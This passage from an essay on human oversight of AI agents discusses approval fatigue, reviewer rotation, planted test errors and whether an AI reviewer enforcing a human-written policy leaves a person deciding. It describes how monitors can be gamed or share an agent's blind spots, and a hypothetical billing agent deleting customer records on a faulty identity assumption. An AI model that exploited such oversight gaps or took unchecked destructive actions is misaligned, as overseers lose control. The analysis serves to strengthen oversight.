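Many of the other proposals from Mitchell and colleagues deliberately make approval slower. For example, the harness might show the engineer a question about what evidence would change her mind, or what assumption her approval rests on. Such questions could expose the reasoning about telephone numbers, but she might also start answering them without thinking, especially if they appear several times an hour. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and a company that slows approval will face pressure to speed it up again.

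Rotation and breaks limit how long anyone spends approving requests. If two engineers share the billing job, neither has to stay alert for eight hours. But the engineer who takes over at one o'clock knows nothing about the morning's work, so each shift change creates a small version of the problem people face when they take over from automation. Rotation would probably suit independent requests better than one long job in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

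Training can teach people what kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping. That alone is unlikely to be enough, since training has a poor record against automation bias. It may help more when combined with the paper's proposal to plant known errors in the agent's output and record whether the reviewer catches them. This test directly measures the reviewer's effect, and a missed error can prompt a break or more training before a real error gets through.

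However, a company could need almost 100 planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points either way. It could collect those results in a few weeks if the reviewer answered hundreds of prompts a day, but it would need almost 100 jobs if she answered five requests per job plus one planted as a test. The rare, serious check-ins that seem most worth keeping are therefore the hardest to measure, and companies would probably have to pool results across many reviewers.

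Mitchell and colleagues also warn that records of people's attention are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without paying attention. An engineer might wait 30 seconds before each approval so that she appears to be reading. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as they resemble real ones.

These measures might work best together, but Mitchell and colleagues only propose them and have not tested the combination on agents. All of them take up a person's time, and a company that finds them too expensive can let software give the approvals instead.

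### If software approves, who decides?

Suppose a second AI reviews each of the billing agent's 400 actions under a policy the engineer wrote, and the engineer sees none of the actions herself. One can argue that she is still the one who decides.

People often decide by setting a rule. A customer who tells her bank to refuse all payments over $500 has decided about each of those payments, even if she never hears of them. An AI reviewer can apply the engineer's rule exactly the same way all day, and in Anthropic's test AI reviewers stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than people did. If deciding means having a reliable influence on what happens, the engineer may decide more by setting a policy that software enforces than by approving 400 requests she barely reads.

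The opposing argument is that a rule settles only the cases it clearly covers. "Don't delete records the company needs" doesn't settle whether the father and son are one customer. Here the AI reviewer judges that. The engineer can't have decided it, because she doesn't know the question came up. Some systems can even refuse an action after she approves it. The billing agent is therefore no longer a tool under the approval definition, which requires a person to approve each action. The AI reviewer alone also couldn't satisfy Article 14, because the law assigns oversight to "natural persons".

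The AI reviewer may not be very independent of the agent either. If it shares the agent's training, it may also assume that a surname and a telephone number are enough to identify a customer. Both AIs would then approve the deletion without anyone questioning that assumption.

Each argument applies to a different kind of policy. If the engineer writes "Nobody may erase the backups before 1 March", she has made the decision and the software only enforces it. If she writes "Block anything harmful", she has left the software to decide what counts as harmful. Most real policies mix the two. To find out where the line falls, a company could give the policy and 50 logged actions to two engineers and ask each to rule on every action independently. Where the policy's wording leads both to the same answer, the software is applying a decision that people have made. The actions they disagree on should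 go to a person, because the policy leaves those decisions to the software. The 60 supposed duplicates would very likely be among them.
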